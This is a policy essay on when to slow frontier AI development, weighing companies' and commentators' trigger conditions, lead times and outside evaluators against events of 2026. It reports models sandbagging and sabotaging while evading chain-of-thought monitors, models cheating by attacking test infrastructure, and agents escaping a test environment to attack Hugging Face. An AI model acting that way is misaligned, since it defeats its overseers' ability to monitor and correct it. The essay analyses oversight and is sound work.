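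The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses automated detectors to check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

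The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after new security requirements were in place. It says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach. The company's most drastic step was therefore a response to an accident as well as to a test result, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

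On 3 September OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability and two days after confirming that the model had it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that most users would not get its strongest abilities, which would go first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders.

#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

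Some of the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible security tasks, with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have had to get past OpenAI's other filters.

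The framework doesn't specify how high the refusal rate must be. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided that the model had passed. It had invited government agencies and outside safety organisations to test what Astra could do, but didn't give them a veto over the release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI also reported that Astra misbehaved less than Sol when nobody told it to evade monitoring.

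The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company accepted delays and large costs. But the Critical rating required only more protection, which OpenAI provided in under a month, whereas Mowshowitz had read the 2023 version as requiring a halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. The rewrite may well make the framework stricter, but it also means that a company can revise a condition just when it applies, which is the risk with any promise that only its author enforces.

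### Whether to slow AI research

By then the debate had moved to "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI development, especially the use of AI to build better AI. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that usually wants technology to move faster, examined pacing in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. They call it a drastic step because of the benefits people would lose, but they don't reject it.

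Fist and Khan think the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that slowing down is a good response. On the first claim, they report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The evidence that automation is already speeding up progress is less clear, and a shortage of computing power or good data could hold progress back.

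On the second claim, they worry that faster progress would give defenders less time. Companies can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before criminals get the same model, but nobody can protect people against a new virus as quickly. They also fear that models would improve faster than companies could learn to control them, and that one company might secretly get far ahead of everyone else.

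If pacing becomes necessary, they want governments to identify which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, set thresholds through careful analysis, and give companies reasons to move staff and computing power to other work, such as useful products, safety research or defences like repairing open-source software. Like Karnofsky, they think concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts agree. This is the best feature of their proposal, but they don't propose any thresholds.

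Fist and Khan do say what governments should do now, such as require more transparency about automated research, develop ways to verify agreements and extend America's lead over other countries. A reader objected that extending the lead could mean speeding up the research that the plan is meant to slow. Fist and Khan see a lead as extra time to manage the risks, but it provides that time only if American companies are willing to give up some of the lead by slowing down.

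Their proposal scores 2 because it names something governments could check (how far companies have automated their research) and describes what a slowdown would consist of. In both this proposal and Ball's support for the letter, an incrementalist prepares for a drastic measure without saying when to use it.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies track and compare their models' perplexity. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text, and that perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this.

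To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is that probability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options.

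Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

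*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had found only three months earlier that monitoring was getting harder, so the first limit might not be far off. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke it. They argued that the rules must be shared, or careful companies would fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause had hurt it competitively.

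The proposal scores 2 because it includes a measurable quantity and a promise not to exceed a limit. It is less exact than OpenAI's own framework but would apply to more companies. Ajeya Cotra, who was by then at METR, called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thought perplexity had serious faults as the basis for a limit.

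Perplexity's main fault is that it doesn't register what a model learns after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a general capability score that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) had noticed the same problem in OpenAI's graph. Perplexity had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

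Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the number worse without making the model worse. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic had thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

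People who want to slow AI down accept much of this criticism and still like the proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example of cheating. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would catch that, but they might miss subtler tricks or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. The three also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or somebody broke it.

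They still think a limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it, because companies could improve it over time. I find this persuasive against Kaplan's first two objections, since a faulty measure is a reason to add better ones. His third is harder to answer, because a limit that moves research toward a more dangerous method could do harm even if everyone obeyed it.

Kaplan wanted companies to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Any of these measures would be closer to what people fear than perplexity is. His position scores 1 because he offered to work with other companies on what to measure but didn't say what level should make them stop.

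| Statement | Kind | Threshold | Measure | Preconditions | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the field approaches recursive self-improvement (November 2025) | Tentative abandonment condition | None | Decide whether to slow down | None stated | 1 |
| OpenAI: a model reaches Critical capability (April 2025) | If-then commitment | Written descriptions, with figures for self-improvement | OpenAI holds back the model until its safeguards suffice | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections | 4 |
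| Anthropic: the risk of catastrophe is significant (February 2026) | If-then commitment | "Significant", with no figure | Anthropic delays development | Anthropic leads the race | 2 |
| Fist and Khan: automated AI research becomes too dangerous (2026) | Tentative abandonment condition | To be set later | Move staff and computing power to safer work | None stated | 2 |
| OpenAI: models reach an agreed perplexity (November 2026) | Proposed if-then commitment | To be agreed | Companies go no further without adequate safeguards | Other companies accept the same limits | 2 |
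| Kaplan: AI improves itself without human oversight (December 2026) | Tentative abandonment condition | None | Avoid it, by means still to be agreed | None stated | 1 |

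## Whether the conditions could be observed in time

A clear condition can still be useless, because the sign it describes may appear only when the harm does. A useful condition needs to give lead time, the time between seeing the warning sign and reaching the danger. The conditions that incrementalists and AI companies have named fall into six types, which would give very different lead times.

| Condition | What someone would measure | Does anyone measure it now? | When the sign comes |
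|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | Test scores, and the length of tasks that AI can finish | Yes, developers and outside groups | Before the harm, if testing comes before use |
| A shift in the offense-defense balance | How often automated attackers beat automated defenders | Mostly the attacking half | Before the harm in a contest, with it in crime figures |
| Proof that novices can cause mass harm | Novices' success at a harmless substitute task | Sometimes | Before the harm, unless the model's weights are already public |
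| Failed corrections | How often a fault returns after a developer has fixed it | Not regularly | With the harm |
| Evidence of lost control | Escapes, concealment and resistance to being shut down | In part, mainly the companies themselves | With small harms, and perhaps before large ones |
| Hidden automation inside companies | How much faster models improve than they used to, and which decisions people still make | METR has measured the speed at Anthropic | Before the harm, but only insiders can see it |

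Capability is the easiest of these conditions to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor give it the least weight because they think harm depends on how people use AI. And METR reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

The offense-defense balance matters more to them, and there is less evidence on it. The tests behind OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra measured how well the model could break in, but not how well defenders with the same model could have kept it out. Narayanan asked for regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to find that out.

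Developers can get specialist help in assessing whether their models could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, a biosecurity group, among the organisations that assess its models. But a trial with novices gives useful warning only if it comes before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a bad result a month after release would come too late to restrict it.

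Buterin's condition about liability depends on failed corrections, which would also be the most direct evidence against Lindblom's method. None of the incrementalists has proposed counting them. A correction can fail only after something has gone wrong, so failed corrections are a useful sign only if the early failures are small.

Loss of control is hard to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk from AI agents that those companies use internally.

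Even finding escapes that have already happened takes a lot of work. According to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, European law requires companies to report serious incidents, but only once they know about them, so a company that searches less has less to report. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they know of. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

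### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't yet tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

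Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage in the meantime, and is cheap to fix.

Incrementalists can fairly claim Collingridge as an ally, because his reasoning is close to Ball's fear that early rules will lock in a wrong guess. But judging decisions by how easily they can be undone also counts against some of what incrementalists recommend, since releasing the weights of a powerful model is about as hard to undo as any decision in AI policy. A licensing rule that expired after two years would be easier to undo, although the officials who ran it, and any companies it protected from competition, might lobby to keep it.

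His advice also supports making it easier to impose controls late. Buterin's chips would do this by letting governments quickly reduce the world's computing power, and so would the plan for a slowdown that Ball asked for in July 2026. Neither requires knowing yet whether a slowdown will be necessary.

### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose observers need 3 months to notice that AI has crossed a threshold, and a government needs another 18 months to put a restriction into effect. The restriction will come in time only if AI crosses the threshold at least 21 months before the danger arises.

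Both figures are realistic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months late. Action took longer in California, where about 19 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, which is only a transparency law.

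If a capability doubles every *d* months, the trigger has to be set at

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−21/*d*)

The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every 7 months. At that rate, it doubles three times in 21 months, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. Other abilities may be improving much faster. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the efficiency with which AI models choose experiments had been doubling about every 3 months. At that rate, it doubles seven times in 21 months, so the trigger must be set at 1/128 of the dangerous level.

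Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do 160 hours of expert research, about a month's work, without help. With a doubling every 7 months, the government would have to start acting when AI could do 20 hours. With a doubling every 3 months, it would have to start when AI could do an hour and a quarter, and few people would consider a pause at that point.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Choosing experiments is only one part of AI research, and the other parts may improve more slowly. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time were 7 months for the first 7 months and then fell to 3.5, there would be five doublings before the dangerous level, and the right trigger would be 1/32 of that level instead of 1/8. A government that had set its trigger at 1/8 would be late, and would find out only after the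 acceleration had begun.

### The price of triggering early

A lower trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms, because progress may stall before it reaches the danger. Suppose each doubling has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A trigger set three doublings early would be right 51% of the time (0.8³), and one set seven doublings early would be right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

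A faster response would improve these odds a lot. If the government had prepared well enough to act in 3 months instead of 18, the trigger would need to come only 6 months before the dangerous level. Even with a doubling every 3 months, the trigger would then be set at a quarter of that level, and the alarm would be right 64% of the time.

A false alarm that triggers a disclosure rule makes companies do some unnecessary paperwork, while one that triggers a year without training new models deprives everyone of whatever those models would have done for them. It therefore makes sense to tie mild measures to early thresholds and drastic ones to late thresholds. For example, companies might have to report on their research at 1/128 of the dangerous level, and a pause might begin at 1/4. At the faster rate, that would leave 15 months to build the means of enforcing a pause.

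This arrangement should appeal to incrementalists because it proceeds in small steps, but it fails if nobody uses the 15 months. If a pause prevented a disaster, critics could also say afterwards that the alarm had been false, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

### Continuous progress or hidden progress

All of this assumes that someone can follow a capability as it rises, which Narayanan thinks is possible. In his conversation with Cotra, he said that if no early warning comes, it will most likely be because people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. He and Kapoor have complained that people who disagree about AI's future also disagree about the present, for example about how fast its use is spreading. They want better measurement of the present before people put more effort into prediction.

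Measurement doesn't help if the important progress happens where outsiders can't see it, as Cotra worried it might. An AI company could use its best systems mainly to build better systems, and sell just enough to keep going. It might put off making a really good personal assistant because that would be much easier later.

Where AI gets its skills also affects how many chances society has to correct mistakes. If developers need billions of examples from each occupation, the main harms will first appear on a small scale, and people can practise dealing with them. Otherwise, society may get only one chance, and Cotra thought it plausible that AI would end up near that extreme. She also doubted that defenders could always rely on some AI systems to restrain others, since systems with bad aims might cooperate.

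Cotra and Narayanan were partly talking about different dates. Narayanan was thinking of when AI would have taken over whole companies, which Cotra said would have to wait for the most cautious users, such as hospitals and law firms. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, particularly from illegal uses, which regulation and customers' preferences don't slow down. A government's lead time depends on the earlier date, because slow adoption in hospitals gives it no extra time to deal with a criminal or an AI laboratory.

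Evidence from November 2026 partly supports both Cotra and Narayanan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace with one jump, at Claude Mythos, while including the unreleased models reveals a general acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR found a factor of about 2. The change was therefore hidden, as Cotra had feared, and even specialists underestimated it. But outsiders found it once the company let them measure, as Narayanan would have predicted.

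In a September note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argued that productivity gains are obvious at once but that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, any trigger that depends on proof of faster progress will go off late, which makes his own earlier position harder to defend. His suggestion that governments regulate AI self-improvement done without people avoids this problem, because an inspector could enforce it without measuring progress.

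Counting output would not be a good substitute. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but nobody has claimed that Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast.

Steve Newman, who writes about AI timelines, said in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* that the most important question is probably how much AI speeds up AI research. He doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer, so he listed things the public could watch, such as agents working for hours in open settings, spending on data centers, and whether AI fits into a workplace as easily as a new employee does. These are useful, but several measure adoption, which would lag behind capabilities if companies kept their best systems for research.

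### What outside evaluators can see

A few outsiders can now see more of what AI companies leave unpublished. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, with some access to unpublished material. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how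 the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

This will be hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

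Such details matter when a company is close to a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's scaling policy, as revised in July, defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private data. By November, Anthropic was saying in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic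 has already crossed it.

Cotra estimated how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by between 4 and 9. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brought her to a very uncertain estimate of 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

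If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation by Cotra gives superintelligence within a year. Narayanan rejects several steps in that argument, starting with the inference that automating tasks speeds up progress. But if the extrapolation turned out to be right, a government that needed 21 months would be too late.

#### Employee-like access at Anthropic

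On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

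In 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine this kind of access. At Anthropic, at least, someone outside the company could now notice the deference to AI that Narayanan said would change his views.

#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

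Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to subvert human control over themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters for lead time because a company can't act on a sign that its monitors miss. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower pilot, in which a Transluce team will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

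In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the programme did not keep Altman's promise. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding because OpenAI had narrowed its access. Apollo had insisted on the right to disclose the limits on its work, so the public can at least tell a reassuring result from an inconclusive one.

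These arrangements cover some of the six types of condition much better than others. METR has measured hidden automation at Anthropic, but OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring and may reveal little about how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI. The pilots are also short. If an ability doubles every three months, it will more than double during Apollo's four-month pilot, and the published results will describe models that OpenAI may already have replaced. To rely on a policy trigger, a government would need permanent evaluators at every leading company, with the right to show officials the evidence that companies redact from public reports.

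### Whether any sign would create agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that even an early, public sign may not persuade people to act. He began with a psychology experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. The students who stayed quiet could see the smoke but didn't want to be the ones who panicked.

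Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the room is no longer embarrassing. He expected no equivalent for AI, and he thought experts' sense of timing would not provide one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also recalled that when he asked a panel of AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, the question was met with silence.

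Responses to METR's findings partly support him. Cotra called the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. They did not surprise Mowshowitz, who changed his views only slightly. Anthropic had published its own figures on automation in September, and Narayanan did not think they suggested that superintelligence was anywhere close.

But Yudkowsky was writing about signs that people have to interpret as they appear. The designers of a real fire alarm decide beforehand how much smoke will set it off and what people should do when it rings. A policy trigger could work the same way, because people who had agreed on the threshold in advance would not have to wait to see how everyone else reacted. His argument therefore gives incrementalists a reason to name their conditions early, when it is easy to agree on them. A government also does not need everyone to agree. By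 September 2026, according to Cotra, that year's incidents and faster progress had convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon, though nobody had told them beforehand which sign to wait for.

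## How the stated conditions fared against the events of 2026

By early December 2026, events had clearly met one stated condition for holding AI back, OpenAI's own Critical threshold in cybersecurity. No condition set by an independent incrementalist had clearly been met, often because the wording lets both sides claim to be right. But Narayanan and Kapoor signed one forecast that proved wrong about mathematics more than two years before its target date, and they have admitted several mistakes about security.

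### Cyberattacks

Narayanan suggested in 2025 that people might need to consider slowing AI down if it began to help attackers more than defenders. The first serious test came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic held the model back from the public and first gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Mythos became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

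Glasswing didn't settle whether attackers were gaining. A model helps defence while only defenders have it. Once attackers get something similar, the balance depends on how many flaws defenders have already repaired, and on whether anyone looks after the systems that no technology company maintains.

A month after Mythos appeared, Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, where growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought AI kept gaining dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that governments should therefore be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

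Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They granted that AI might upset the offense-defense balance, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They called Glasswing and an OpenAI programme of cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they expected this to gain a few months at most, and governments would need to use that time to build resilience. For example, friendly experts could use AI to attack hospitals' and small businesses' systems and expose their weaknesses, and rewards for reporting flaws could cover more than technology companies' products.

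Kapoor and Narayanan explained why governments neglect resilience work. Congress has to pass laws and find money, agencies have to cooperate, and in the United States many people can block the process. Restricting AI companies is easier, because a president can do it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will "be forced to take extraordinary actions", such as nonproliferation.

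They were predicting that governments would turn to nonproliferation if resilience was neglected, and they expected nonproliferation to be more onerous and less effective than resilience. This isn't a new condition for abandoning their position, because predicting that a bad policy will become unavoidable doesn't commit them to supporting it.

Their reluctance comes partly from history. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. Congress later passed a much narrower version. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a counterexample in which terrorists' use of dynamite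 led Americans to accept more surveillance by the FBI.

The strongest evidence about attack came on 1 December, only eight months after Mythos beat the small network. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

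The test has serious limits as evidence about the offense-defense balance. It shows what the models can do to a well-built network when no defenders are watching it or throwing intruders out. The institute also ran the models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the same help. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

OpenAI's agents had met real defenders in July, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack reached four accounts and that security researchers considered it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. This suggests that active defence is still very useful. However, the agents were only trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Criminals who wanted money or disruption would choose different targets, and Astra is probably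 a much better attacker than the models of early summer.

Other developers' models are improving too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, noted in November that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, could compromise the Firefox browser. He also reported the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the biggest theft of its kind. Criminals robbed such exchanges long before AI could help them, so the size of a theft doesn't show that AI has given attackers an advantage over defenders.

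In September, before the institute's result, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that better agents could plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They weren't yet certain, but they thought widespread cyberattacks by AI agents might soon be possible and called for urgent action to help defenders. In 2025 Narayanan had seen no evidence of such a shift in any field, so his view is now closer to the condition he set. Nobody can say whether events have met that condition, because he never said how large the shift would have to be. A contest with models like Astra on both sides would help to judge this much more than another test of attack alone.

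### A smallpox trial

Narayanan gave one condition for supporting drastic policy measures, a trial in which AI helps novices make smallpox. It appears not to have been met, since nothing announced in 2026 seems to match it.

In the reply to Thompson, he and Kapoor emphasised what an attacker needs besides advice, such as materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They wanted governments to track dangerous materials, screen orders for synthetic biology, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help. The last suggestion is close to the trial Cotra asked about, except that hers involved random high-school students instead of experts.

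The same essay makes the trigger harder to apply. Narayanan had said a pause could matter only if open models weren't competitive with the leading ones, and he and Kapoor now put the gap at a few months. If a trial produced the alarming result tomorrow, he could reasonably say, under his own wording, either that the pause had come too late or that a few months would be enough for DNA suppliers to improve their checks.

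### Government restrictions on releases

Extraordinary action came within weeks of Kapoor and Narayanan's warning, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June.

Ball, the incrementalist who responded most directly to the June restrictions, opposed them as licensing without clear requirements. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote before the restrictions, when an order on voluntary testing was only a rumour. They had few objections to that order, but rumours of compulsory licensing worried them, as did the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. They saw both as signs that the government was starting to control what companies may share, so they probably would not have backed the June restrictions as imposed.

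The episode fits their prediction that a government without better tools will restrict AI companies. It is doubtful that the restrictions made anyone safer. The government delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, which never compromised the UK institute's hardest network, but let OpenAI decide whether to release Astra, which compromised it every time. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, though it kept the model's strongest cyber abilities from most users. This system has no clear threshold for restricting a model. People who want licensing could agree with Ball about that and conclude that the government should publish one.

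### Lost control and failed corrections

The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit vulnerable software (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The models broke into the infrastructure around the test, escaped onto the internet and attacked the company. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had done it. Observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

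None of the independent incrementalists had said that an escape would make them support a pause. Narayanan had told people to assume every model would be able to escape. The attack still weakened part of his and Kapoor's argument. They had argued in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but this harm came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

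Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in September. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to AI's "jaggedness", meaning that it is far better at some tasks than others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. These are substantial admissions about several things that matter for deciding when to act.

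They didn't conclude that governments should pause AI. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in control methods, which restrain an agent even if its aims are bad. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They also propose standards for how AI companies organise themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier". Such standards would become a drastic measure if a regulator could stop the work of a company that broke them.

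Kapoor and Narayanan also count the incidents as evidence for continuity, because the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and because the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* goes further and argues that people should "even welcome" such incidents. It compares them to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected 10% of the machines on the internet and led governments and companies to prepare for deliberate attacks.

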